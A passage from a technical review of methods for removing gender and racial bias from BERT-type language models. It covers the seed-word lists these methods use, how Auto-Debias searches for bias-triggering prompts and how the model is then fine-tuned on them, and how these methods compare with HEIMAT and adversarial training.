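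Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues encountered a similar gap between topics and stereotypes when they analysed web text from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), they first looked for words that were unusually common in sentences about a particular group. Their score for a word w and a group a is

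p(w | a) / average of p(w | a′) over all groups a′

where p(w | a) is the probability that w occurs in a sentence mentioning the group. If "bomb" occurred in 0.3% of the sentences about Arabs and in an average of 0.1% across all the groups, its score would be 3. The highest-scoring words for "arab" included "palestinian", "israeli" and "syrian", which are related to the subject but are not stereotypes.

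Udagawa and colleagues then trained a classifier to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards the group. They divided the share of sentences with a given label by one third, the average share across the three labels. If 80% of the sentences containing "arab" and "bomb" were negative, this second ratio would be 2.4. The final score is the smaller of the two ratios, so a word must be both unusually common and unusually negative to rank highly on the negative list. That list for "arab" included "terrorist" and "bomb", while the positive list included "generosity" and "hospitality". The new scores also agreed better with an existing collection of common stereotypes.

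Even so, some of the negative words for "black", such as "cops", "shot" and "breathe", probably come from news reports of police violence rather than from beliefs about black people. The labels would also be less useful for "mathematical theory", because a sentence can connect mathematics with men without being positive or negative about them. A phrase filter for academic subjects would need direct evidence of a gender association.

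The same study partly addresses the ambiguity of group words such as "black" and "white", which Guo and colleagues say makes racial bias harder to reduce. Udagawa and colleagues trained another classifier to separate sentences such as "a group of Asian visitors" from those about "Asian cuisine". The classifier had moderate agreement with the larger language model that labeled its training data, about 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators agreed with one another about as well, so some of the ambiguity may be hard for anyone to resolve.

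### How the choice of words affects bias measurements

Researchers often reuse word lists without testing them. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. It calls every word on these lists a seed, whether the word describes a group, such as women, or a concept, such as unpleasantness. The table shows where the lists came from, and some papers used several sources.

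| Source of the words | Papers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A body of text | 7 | Unsuitable words remain unless someone removes them |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | Frequency and meaning may differ in a new text |
| Social science | 6 | Even a widely cited list may be unreliable |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' biases affect the list |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | A list tested in one field may not suit another |
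| Crowdsourcing | 2 | Popular stereotypes can enter the list |
| Population statistics | 2 | The categories may be crude and the data mostly American |

Auto-Debias uses lists from earlier research on bias, some of which came from social science. The phrase filter instead uses seeds chosen by a person and phrases from Wikipedia.

Some of the lists would distort almost any measurement. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a model associates domestic work with women would partly reflect that "mom" is a female word. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds a prejudice into the definition of the concept.

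Antoniak and Mimno showed that the choice of group words can change the conclusion a scholar reaches. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They trained word embeddings on Goodreads reviews and measured how close female words were to a set of unpleasant words, using lists of female words from several published papers. With some lists there was no significant difference between the two kinds of review, while with others the difference was much larger.

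How the words were paired also affected the results. With pairs such as man/woman and he/she, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction that separated male from female words. When they shuffled the pairs, no single direction dominated. For social class, however, the shuffled pairs produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the original pairs, so the obvious pairing is not always the most effective.

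Pairing should matter for prompt search too, because the JSD compares the predictions for words in the same matched set. "He" and "she" differ mostly in gender. If a list paired "he" with "mother", the JSD would also reflect the difference between a pronoun and a family role, so the search might choose prompts about parenthood.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper and correspondence with Antoniak. They confirmed most of the findings, including the large variation between lists meant to represent the same group.

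Antoniak and Mimno found that the more similar two word lists were, the less variation the direction between them explained. The correlation was −0.67 in Wikipedia text, and they described similar trends in their other texts. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the Goodreads reviews. The effect of a word list may therefore depend on the text as well as on the words.

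Both studies used single words and embeddings that give each word a fixed vector, so they provide only indirect evidence about phrases in BERT. Antoniak and Mimno expect their findings to extend to models whose vectors depend on context. They cite Sedoc and Ungar's 2019 study of such models, in which names and pronouns led to different measures of bias. Some word classes in that study captured an unintended property, such as age, instead of gender.

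A direct test would run General Phrase Debiaser several times with different seeds and compare the resulting models. Shi and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They name the four topics in their paper but not the individual seeds or the value of Kₚ, so readers have to look for those in the code. Antoniak and Mimno recommend publishing complete seed lists with the reasons for choosing them, and found that earlier researchers had often left theirs in code repositories without explanation.

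### Other ways to find stereotypes

Guo and colleagues propose querying the model itself, which would provide the evidence that the phrase filter lacks. If BERT fills the blank in "The woman worked as a [blank]" with "nurse" and "maid" much more often than in the same sentence about a man, the model associates those words with gender, whatever their topic. The completions would still need checking, because "waitress" is also among BERT's top predictions for a woman and has a legitimate connection to gender. They would also depend on how the prompt is worded.

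The two approaches could be combined. A program could collect phrases from Wikipedia, compare their probabilities after "he" and "she" in a range of prompts, and keep only those whose probabilities differ. This would leave out neutral phrases such as "railway station", though a person would still have to remove phrases like "feminist art".

Crowdsourcing can show whether people, rather than a model, associate a phrase with a group. Antoniak and Mimno describe a 2019 study by Kozlowski and colleagues, who asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate items on scales of gender, race and class. A list of 624 phrases is short enough to rate the same way. The risk of adding popular stereotypes to the list is less serious here, because a list for debiasing is supposed to contain them. The choice of raters still matters, because American raters may not know the stereotypes of other countries.

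Language models can also generate stereotypes on a much larger scale, as they did for SeeGULL, the collection that Udagawa and colleagues used to check their results. Human raters from different regions then assessed those stereotypes. Udagawa and colleagues suggest using language models to expand their own list of 97 group words, which does not yet cover age, marital status or political belief. This could fill some of the gaps that Guo and colleagues identified, including groups defined by education or income. But the new lists may inherit biases from the models that produce them. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, since they trained their classifier to recognise negative sentences using judgments from another language model, Mixtral.

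*Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) introduced the use of dictionaries instead of lists of stereotypes, because earlier methods required researchers to specify each bias in advance with word lists. However, this approach applies to word embeddings, and prompt search still needs a list of possible answers to compare.

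## Searching for the prompts that trigger the most bias

Once Auto-Debias has its lists of group words and stereotype words, it searches for the prompts on which the model's predictions differ most between groups. Every prompt consists of a group word, then one to five words that the program chooses, then a blank. The program can therefore produce "she professional [blank]" but not "A good job for her is [blank]".

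### How the search works

Guo and colleagues use a variant of beam search. They set K, the number of candidates kept at each length, to 100 and the maximum length to five words, and they take the candidate words from a list of 5,000. The program works as follows:

1. It treats each of the 5,000 words as a one-word prompt.
2. It puts every group word in front of each prompt, adds a blank at the end and runs the model.
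3. It scores each prompt by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predictions for the different groups, counting only the stereotype words.
4. It keeps the 100 prompts with the highest scores and copies them into a pool.
5. It extends each of those 100 prompts by every word on the list and returns to step 2, stopping after it has scored the five-word prompts.

The pool then contains 500 prompts, 100 of each length. Auto-Debias trains on all of them, including the shorter ones, whereas an ordinary beam search usually returns only the finished texts from the last round. Prompts don't need a minimum JSD to enter the pool, so the hundredth-best one-word prompt is included even if thousands of rejected five-word prompts score higher.

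The published algorithm shows the score for a single matched set of group words, such as he/she. The lists contain many sets, and the algorithm does not specify how to combine their scores. The training loss adds up the JSDs of all the sets, so the search probably does too. General Phrase Debiaser (Shi et al.) does so explicitly.

### Two rounds with a small vocabulary

Suppose the list contains only "became", "professional", "quiet" and "the", K is 2, and the stereotype words are "manager" and "receptionist". The table gives invented probabilities for "manager" in the first round, and the remaining probability goes to "receptionist".

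| Prompt | "manager" after "he" | "manager" after "she" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| became | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.046 |
| quiet | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| the | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The program keeps "professional" and "became". In the second round it adds each of the four words to both, which gives eight candidates. The algorithm allows a word to appear twice.

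| Prompt | "manager" after "he" | "manager" after "she" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional became | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.148 |
| became the | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.138 |
| became professional | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.133 |
| professional the | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| professional professional | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| became became | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.020 |
| professional quiet | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| became quiet | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

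The program keeps "professional became" and "became the", so the pool now has four prompts. One of them reads like English ("he became the [blank]"), but the search doesn't select for that.

Beam search can miss the best prompt. If "the professional" had a JSD of 0.2, it would beat every prompt in the second table, but the program would never test it because it dropped "the" in the first round. The program is most likely to miss prompts that contain function words such as "the" and "as", which reveal little by themselves but are needed in natural sentences. For example, it can test "He worked as a [blank]" only if it keeps "worked as" in the second round.

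The example also assumes that the two stereotype words take up all the probability. BERT spreads probability over about 30,000 tokens, and punctuation may take a large share because the prompt ends at the blank without a full stop. Guo and colleagues compute each probability over the entire vocabulary and then consider only the stereotype words, but they don't state whether they rescale those probabilities to add up to 1.

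Rescaling the probabilities could change which prompts the search selects. Suppose "manager" and "receptionist" have probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 after "he", and 0.0003 and 0.0007 after "she". With rescaling, the JSD is about 0.13, the same as if the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 after "he", and 0.3 and 0.7 after "she". Without rescaling, it is a thousand times smaller. A search that rescales can therefore select prompts for which the model would almost never produce a stereotype word. Without rescaling, the search will favour prompts that make such words likely.

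### What the search costs

The first round tests 5,000 prompts. Each of the next four rounds tests 100 × 5,000 = 500,000, for a total of 2,005,000. The model processes every prompt once for each group word, so a single pair such as he/she requires about 4 million predictions, and 50 pairs would require about 200 million. Extra stereotype words add almost no computation, because each prediction includes scores for all possible answers.

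Testing every five-word prompt would be impossible, since 5,000 words can form about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Beam search makes the problem manageable, but it is still slow. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that debiasing with Auto-Debias took 20 hours on an A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory.

Shi and colleagues give two reasons for using the same limit of 5,000 frequent Wikipedia words. The first is speed, since searching BERT's full vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would take six times as many predictions. The second is noise, which also concerned Guo and colleagues. An earlier search method without this limit produced prompts such as "gymnasium brotherdicative himself another", in which word fragments have run together. The limit keeps fragments out but doesn't ensure that the words make sense in sequence.

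### Where the idea comes from

The search method comes from work on fooling language programs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that cause the same error on almost any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Their program started with a dummy string such as "the the the" and replaced its words one at a time, using beam search to keep the best versions. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same technique to find words that help a masked language model give correct answers. Their template for factual questions, a subject followed by searched words and a blank, is almost the same as the one in Auto-Debias. Guo and colleagues replaced the subject with a group word and searched for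 maximum disagreement instead of a correct answer.

AutoPrompt needs labeled examples, which the AutoPrompt paper lists as a drawback. Auto-Debias doesn't need them because it can measure disagreement between groups without knowing a correct answer. But AutoPrompt takes much less computation. It uses a gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement word would improve the result, then runs the model only on the 10 to 100 most promising words. Auto-Debias runs the model on every candidate, so its scores are exact.

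Both older methods also blocked words that would make the search trivial. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words such as "amazing" from their attacks on review classifiers, and Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and correct answers from their factual prompts. Guo and colleagues describe no such filter. If "actress" were on the frequency list, the program could choose it and compare "he actress [blank]" with "she actress [blank]". The difference in the model's predictions might come from the mismatch between "he" and "actress" rather than from a stereotype about work.

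### The prompts found for BERT

Guo and colleagues print 27 of the prompts that their search found for gender bias in BERT. These are typical:

| Length | Searched words |
|---|---|
| 1 | professional; political; liberal; substitute; united |
| 2 | united domestic; substitute foreign; athletic and |
| 3 | professional domestic real; former united free |
| 4 | former united choice for; professional domestic central victoria |
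| 5 | former united choice for new; united former feature right and |

In use, the four-word prompt "former united choice for" becomes "he former united choice for [blank]" and "she former united choice for [blank]". Guo and colleagues concede that their prompts are ungrammatical, which they say is normal for automatic search, but note that the prompts contain words related to stereotypes, such as "professional", "political" and "liberal".

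That is true of only some prompts. "United" appears in 9 of the 16 printed prompts that have more than one word, and it has no obvious link to gender at work. Four of the one-word prompts, "united", "substitute", "premier" and "professional", would fit easily in a football report, so the search may have found an association between men and sport. Guo and colleagues do not investigate this.

The repetition also suggests that the 500 prompts are less varied than one would expect from their number. Every longer prompt begins with a shorter one that the program has already kept, as with "former united choice for" and "former united choice for new". If a few beginnings score highly, their extensions can fill most of the 100 places. Ordinary beam search has no rule to prevent this, and Guo and colleagues do not add one.

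### A stereotype or a quirk of the model?

People are unlikely to type "she former united choice for" into a program. A high JSD on such a prompt reflects a real property of the model, but that property may not affect its predictions for sentences that people write.

Some evidence suggests that models process nonsensical prompts differently from those written by people. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two GPT-type models on factual questions, using prompts written by people and prompts found by AutoPrompt. The AutoPrompt prompts worked better, raising accuracy from 29.5% to 43.4% in the smaller model. But their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was about 70 times as high. The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds,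 including prompts learned as vectors, and 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind.

If the same holds for BERT, training on searched prompts could change parts of the network that matter little for ordinary sentences. The comparison is indirect, however, because Kervadec and colleagues did not study bias or masked language models, and their search could use fragments and symbols that the 5,000-word list excludes.

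Prompts written by people can mislead too. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) found that simple templates produced a larger preference for "he" over "she" than natural sentences did. Part of that preference may have come from the model's default behaviour rather than the profession in the sentence. The wording of a template also mattered, since "desired" produced more bias than "wanted".

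A nonsensical trigger can still reveal something general. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding the word "nobody" to it reduced one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03%. The same word reduced another model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50%, even though the search had not used that model. Wallace and colleagues traced such triggers to known biases in the training data. Similarly, Shin and colleagues found that "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", an ungrammatical string made mostly of sports words, was a good prompt for the position an athlete plays.

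Researchers could check bias-triggering prompts in the same way. If the prompts found for BERT also produced a high JSD in ALBERT, they would be more likely to reflect a stereotype that both models learned from similar text. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the prompts transfer. Another check would keep some group words out of the search and then test the prompts on them. A prompt chosen with he/she and man/woman should also produce different predictions for "uncle" and "aunt" if it triggers a gender bias, but not if it depends on an odd interaction with one pronoun.

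A third possibility is to leave out the searched words and compare "he [blank]" with "she [blank]". The JSD of these bare prompts would measure how much of the difference comes from the group words alone. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) uses a related control for factual prompts, replacing the subject with a mask symbol to see which answers the rest of the prompt makes more likely.

### Scoring phrases with several tokens

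General Phrase Debiaser uses the same search settings as Auto-Debias but scores prompts differently, because a phrase such as "mathematical theory" needs more than one blank.

The program sorts the 624 stereotype phrases by their number of tokens. For phrases with two tokens it puts two blanks at the end of the prompt, for phrases with three tokens it puts three, and so on. The model gives a score, or logit, to each token at each blank. If a phrase has n tokens and sₗ is the score of its l-th token at the l-th blank, its total score is

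S(phrase) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

A softmax turns the total scores into probabilities:

P(phrase) = exp(S(phrase)) / Σ exp(S(phrase′))

The sum in the denominator covers only the listed phrases with the same number of tokens. The program computes these probabilities for each group word, takes the JSD between the groups, and adds up the JSDs for all phrase lengths and matched sets of group words. The published equations also include the sum over lengths in the definition of the JSD for a single length, presumably by mistake.

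Suppose that "mathematical theory" and "dance art" are the only phrases with two tokens. (The split into tokens is an assumption here, as a model may divide a long word into pieces.) For one candidate prompt, the model gives these scores:

| | "mathematical theory" | "dance art" |
|---|---|---|
| Score after "he" | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 | 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Probability after "he" | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Score after "she" | 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.0 | 1.6 + 2.9 = 4.5 |
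| Probability after "she" | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The JSD between the two distributions is about 0.105. If the one-token phrases had a JSD of 0.020 and the three-token phrases 0.040, the prompt would score 0.165 for this pair of group words.

Adding the scores is the same as multiplying the model's probabilities for the separate tokens and then rescaling the results across the list. This would be the true probability of a phrase only if the blanks were independent. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) makes the same assumption, because BERT gives a distribution for each blank but no joint distribution over several.

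The assumption is poor for set phrases. In the example, "mathematical art" would score 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.5 after "he", above the 3.5 for "dance art", because the model predicts the second word without using the first. The list keeps "mathematical art" out of the comparison, but the phrases on the list have the same problem. If "mathematical theory" and "music theory" are both listed, "theory" adds the same score to both and cancels out in the softmax. Their relative probability then depends only on how well "mathematical" and "music" fit the first blank.

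Using every token is better than relying on the most probable one. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023) compared ways of combining the scores of several blanks and got the best results by averaging them. In its example phrases, "volleyball player", "squash player" and "golf player", the word "player" may have the highest score, but only the first word tells the phrases apart. Averaging ranks phrases of equal length in the same order as summing.

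Other methods fill the blanks one after another. *X-FACTR* (2020) describes one version that works from left to right and another that starts with the most confident prediction, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. A program could score listed phrases similarly, by putting "mathematical" in the first blank before reading off the score for "theory". But it would need a separate run of the model for each different first word, which would take a lot of computation with 2 million candidate prompts. The method Shi and colleagues chose needs just one run for each phrase length and group word. Even so, phrases of one to four tokens would quadruple the number of runs in Auto-Debias.

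Because each length has its own softmax, the program also can't directly compare phrases of different lengths. If "he" made the one-token phrase "algebra" more likely while "she" made the two-token phrase "oil painting" more likely, it would not compare the two. A phrase that was the only one of its length would always have a probability of 1, so it would add nothing to the JSD however strong its link to gender. Each length also contributes one JSD to the total, so a group of three long phrases can influence the choice of prompts as much as a group of 300 short ones.

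### Does searching beat random or handwritten prompts?

The search should find prompts with a higher JSD than random or handwritten ones, because it selects for high JSD. It is less clear whether training on those prompts removes more bias. The equalizing loss might work about as well on any 500 prompts, in which case the search would add computation for little benefit.

Neither the main text nor the appendix of Auto-Debias tests whether the prompts found by the search work better than random or handwritten ones. Guo and colleagues compare their method with other debiasing techniques, but those techniques differ from it in much more than the choice of prompts. Shi and colleagues do not report a test with random or handwritten prompts either.

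For other tasks, prompts found by automatic search have often worked better than handwritten ones. Shin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 63.2% with a handwritten prompt to 82.3% with a searched one. On factual questions, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with searched prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. The advantage varied widely between types of question. For capital cities, the handwritten prompt "[city] is the capital of [blank]" scored 73.93%, while the searched prompt scored 40.17%.

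Random prompts may be hard to beat. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified text using random strings of tokens as separators, the short texts placed between an input and the model's answer. They drew 160 strings, tested each on 64 labeled examples and kept the best. With the large version of GPT-2, this method averaged 62.3% accuracy over nine tasks, compared with 62.0% for a method in which a language model proposes improved separators and 50.5% for the ordinary separator "Answer:". Without the selection step, random strings averaged only 46.9%.

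This suggests two controls for Auto-Debias. One would train the model on 500 strings of random words from the 5,000-word list, to test whether the choice of prompts matters. The other would generate 5,000 such strings, calculate their JSDs and keep the best 500, which would take about 0.25% as much computation as the full search. If those 500 prompts reduced bias equally well, most of the 20 hours that Lan and colleagues recorded would be unnecessary.

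Lan and colleagues' own method, HEIMAT, is the closest later comparison. It trains on readable prompts and also minimizes a JSD loss. A language model, DeepSeek, writes sentences from six templates. For example, one describes a truck driver and then states that people describe this person's gender as [blank]. The model under study fills in the blank, and further prompts for synonyms and opposites expand its answers into a set of group words. HEIMAT then puts each group word into the sentence, hides the part about the job, and trains the model to make the same predictions for every group.

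Lan and colleagues report that HEIMAT took half an hour. It also did better than Auto-Debias on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two near-identical sentences. The ideal score is 50%. For gender, the score fell from 58.01% in the original BERT to 54.92% with Auto-Debias and 50.00% with HEIMAT. For race, Auto-Debias raised the score from 58.12% to 65.05%, while HEIMAT lowered it to 47.48%.

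These results show that a method can do well without searching for nonsensical prompts, but they do not isolate the effect of using readable ones. HEIMAT also generates 20,000 prompts, 40 times as many as Auto-Debias, and gets its group words from the model instead of a fixed list. The number of prompts made a large difference. BERT originally scored 60.48% on CrowS-Pairs as a whole, and HEIMAT reduced this to 57.63% with 5,000 prompts and 51.86% with 20,000. Lan and colleagues did not test 500 readable prompts, so each searched prompt might still be more effective than a readable one.

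Search may also have an advantage that average scores would not capture. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) warn that prepared collections of prompts can miss less obvious triggers, even in models that have undergone debiasing. A fair comparison for masked language models would therefore also count the biases that only a search finds, and check that they appear in sentences people might write.

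## Fine-tuning the model on the prompts found

After the search, Auto-Debias has 500 prompts on which the model's predictions differ between groups. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to make those predictions agree.

### The equalizing loss

For one prompt x, Guo and colleagues take the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predictions for the group words in a matched set, and add up the results for all the sets:

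loss(x) = Σₖ JSD(p₁⁽ᵏ⁾, …, pₘ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here k numbers the sets, such as he/she and man/woman, and pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction when the i-th word of set k fills the slot. The total loss is the average over the pool P:

L = (1/|P|) Σ loss(x), with the sum running over the prompts x in P

If a prompt had a JSD of 0.13 for he/she and 0.05 for man/woman, its loss would be 0.18. With a second prompt whose loss was 0.10, the total loss would be the average of the two, 0.14.

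The search looks for the prompts with the highest JSD without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning then changes the parameters to lower the JSD on those prompts, which stay fixed.

### One training step

For the prompt "became professional" from the earlier search example, "manager" has a probability of 0.80 after "he" and 0.30 after "she", and "receptionist" has the remaining 0.20 and 0.70. The JSD is 0.133.

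The program first calculates how the JSD would change if each of the model's scores rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. For the score of word v after the i-th group word, it is

(1/m) × pᵢ(v) × [log(pᵢ(v)/M(v)) − KLD(pᵢ ‖ M)]

where M is again the average distribution. For "manager" after "he", this gives ½ × 0.80 × (0.375 − 0.138) ≈ 0.095. The result is positive, so a higher score would increase the disagreement, and training lowers the score. For "manager" after "she", it gives ½ × 0.30 × (−0.606 − 0.127) ≈ −0.110, so training raises the score. The gradients for "receptionist" have the same sizes and opposite signs.

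If the program could change the scores directly, subtracting each gradient from its score would have this effect:

| | "manager" after "he" | "manager" after "she" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.133 |
| After the step | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.092 |

At each training step, the program traces the gradient back through the network and slightly adjusts each parameter. All prompts share these parameters, so a step that makes "manager" less likely after "he became professional" can also affect ordinary sentences about men and managers. The method depends on this, because it is meant to reduce bias in ordinary text as well as on the 500 ungrammatical prompts. But for the same reason, training can also damage predictions that have nothing to do with bias.

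The gradient shrinks as the predictions converge. At probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, it is about an eighth as large as in the example, so the prompts whose predictions still differ most have the most influence on each step.

### Training settings

Guo and colleagues train the model for one epoch, or one pass through the 500 prompts. They use AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's update, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The training runs on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card.

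For a single pair of group words, an epoch takes 1,000 predictions, compared with about 4 million for the search. Training for ten epochs instead of one would barely increase the total computing time, so limits on computing time are unlikely to prevent overtraining.

The researchers debias gender and race in separate experiments, with five runs for each model. Their results tables give only the averages, which don't show how much the runs vary. They left RoBERTa out of the race experiment because its measured racial bias was already close to zero.

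General Phrase Debiaser also uses AdamW. Shi and colleagues update all of the model's parameters because Kaneko and Bollegala had found bias throughout the network. They train on career, math, art and science together, which avoids a separate round for each topic. This stage uses the weighted phrase list and an extended list of group words.

They also use early stopping, which ends training when some measure stops improving, but they don't name the measure. If it was the JSD, training would have continued as long as the predictions kept converging, even if the model's other abilities got worse. If it was performance on ordinary text, early stopping would have protected those abilities.

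### Which words the loss covers

Shi and colleagues claim that Auto-Debias adjusts the model's entire vocabulary, while their own loss covers only stereotype phrases. They present the narrower loss as an advantage because it should affect unrelated words less.

As published, Auto-Debias compares only listed words or phrases. Guo and colleagues define the equalizing loss for words "in a certain stereotyped word list", and their search algorithm also considers only the stereotype words.

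The confusion may come from the Auto-Debias paper's formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums over the whole vocabulary. But Shi and colleagues print the same formula, so it is not evidence that the two methods differ.

The methods may still calculate probabilities differently. If Auto-Debias doesn't rescale the probabilities of the stereotype words, a higher score for "banana" lowers the probability of "manager", and the gradient reaches the score of every token. General Phrase Debiaser applies its softmax only to listed phrases, so the score for "banana" has no effect unless it is listed.

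Anyone reusing Auto-Debias should therefore check whether its released code selects the stereotype words before or after the softmax. If it selects them before, the two methods are alike in this respect. Otherwise, Shi and colleagues would be right that the methods differ in which scores training changes, but not in which words the loss compares.

Even a loss computed only on the listed words can change the predictions for other words, because the parameters are shared. Shi and colleagues claim in their introduction that their method does not affect words and knowledge unrelated to gender. Later they claim only that it has less impact on unrelated words, which is more plausible, but they do not measure how the predictions for unlisted words change.

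HEIMAT, the method that trains on readable prompts, minimizes the JSD over the model's entire vocabulary, so it needs no list of stereotype words. But this training also reduces legitimate differences. Lan and colleagues give the example that Christians are more likely than people of other religions to appear in churches, and they leave separating such knowledge from harmful bias to future work.

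### What a loss of zero allows

The JSD is zero whenever the predictions match, so a model can minimize the loss with useless predictions. For example, a model that gave each of its 30,000 tokens a probability of 1/30,000 in every blank would have a loss of zero on every prompt, but it could no longer predict which word belongs there.

Other unwanted outcomes depend on whether the program rescales the probabilities of the listed words to add up to 1. The table gives invented probabilities for "manager" and "receptionist", in that order, and the remaining probability belongs to other tokens.

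| Outcome | After "he" | After "she" | JSD without rescaling | JSD with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| "Manager" for everyone | 0.90, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Both words become rare | 0.0008, 0.0002 | 0.0003, 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.133 |
| Both words become rare for women only | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.008, 0.002 | 0.021 | 0 |

Without rescaling, the model can lower its loss to about a hundredth by making both job titles rare, without weakening the association between men and "manager". Rescaling prevents this, but the model can then make both jobs ten times as likely for men as for women and still have a loss of zero, because the ratio of managers to receptionists is the same for both. General Phrase Debiaser has this second problem, since its softmax covers only the listed phrases of each length.

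These outcomes are hypothetical. Fine-tuning starts with a working model and makes small changes, so it is more likely to produce a model close to the original than to destroy all of its predictions. But the equalizing loss has no term that rewards staying close, so only the small learning rate and short training time limit how far the model can move.

*ADEPT* (2022) adds such a term in a related method. It trains a prompt made of continuous numbers, which supplements the model's input, to reduce bias. The total loss is

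L = L_bias + λ L_representation

where L_bias is a sum of Jensen-Shannon divergences, L_representation is a term meant to preserve the model's representations, and λ sets how much that term counts. If λ is too small, the model can still lose useful information; if it is too large, the bias may remain. The term makes the trade-off explicit but does not remove it.

HEIMAT's loss is the JSD alone, as in Auto-Debias. Comparing the whole vocabulary stops the model from making both job titles rare for women only, because that would raise the JSD. But the model can still make them rare for everyone, and the JSD stays at about 0.0001 if the other tokens have the same probabilities after "he" and "she". The model can also still make other predictions that are equal but useless.

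### The comparison with adversarial training

Guo and colleagues compare their method to adversarial training, in which a program generates inputs that a model handles badly and then trains the model on them. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the general aim is

min over θ of [max over x of loss(x; θ)]

The inner maximum is the worst input for the current model, and training is meant to make even that input harmless. Auto-Debias is similar in that it searches for prompts that maximize disagreement, then trains the model to minimize it.

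The Auto-Debias paper distinguishes bias-triggering prompts from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is usually an ordinary input with a small change that causes an error, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels. Auto-Debias builds its prompts from scratch and has no correct answer to compare with the model's prediction.

Adversarial training normally generates new inputs as the model changes, but Auto-Debias searches for prompts once, on the original model, and never updates its pool. Training can therefore reduce the JSD on all 500 prompts while other prompts continue to trigger bias. It might also create new triggers, because each step changes parameters that affect every prompt.

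A second search would test whether the debiasing extends beyond the training prompts. The program would run the same beam search on the debiased model and compare the average JSD of the 500 new prompts with that of the original 500 before training. Suppose training reduced the original average from 0.20 to 0.02. If the new prompts averaged 0.03, the debiasing would have extended well beyond the training prompts. If they averaged 0.19, the model would be about as biased on the new prompts as it had been on the original ones before training.

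The program could then train on the new prompts and search again, as in adversarial training. This would add a lot of computation, since the search accounts for nearly all of what Auto-Debias uses. It would also need a stopping rule, because a search over so many possible prompts will probably always find some with a fairly high JSD, and each further round of training could damage the model further.

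Neither Guo and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report a second search, and Lan and colleagues also generate their prompts before training begins. The closest test involves text-to-image models. Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that don't mention gender but make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce mostly men or mostly women. Their beam search used a language model to keep the prompts readable and classifiers to estimate the gender of the person in the image from the image model's internal activations.

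They also ran the search on a version of the model that other researchers had debiased by fine-tuning. When given ordinary prompts about occupations, this version showed men in 49% of its images, which suggests that the debiasing had worked. But the search found prompts for which it showed men in 76% of images, compared with 91% for the original model. Much of the bias therefore remained on prompts unlike those in the occupation test.

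The search was less successful for other target groups. Prompts meant to produce images of women did so in only 42% of the debiased model's images, compared with 51% for ordinary occupation prompts. For white people, the search reached about 40%, while a language model told to write subtly biased prompts reached 54%, so a failed search is weak evidence that no triggers remain.

In a preliminary experiment, Plitsis and colleagues trained the debiased model for another 2,000 steps on prompts the search had found. Prompts from the strongest search for male bias then produced men in 47% of images, compared with 71% without the extra training. The perplexity of the prompts differed between the two models, which suggests that the researchers ran the search separately on each. The drop in male images supports alternating between search and training, but the experiment covers only one round, and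 readable prompts for an image model are very different from strings such as "former united choice for".

### Over-tuning and when to stop

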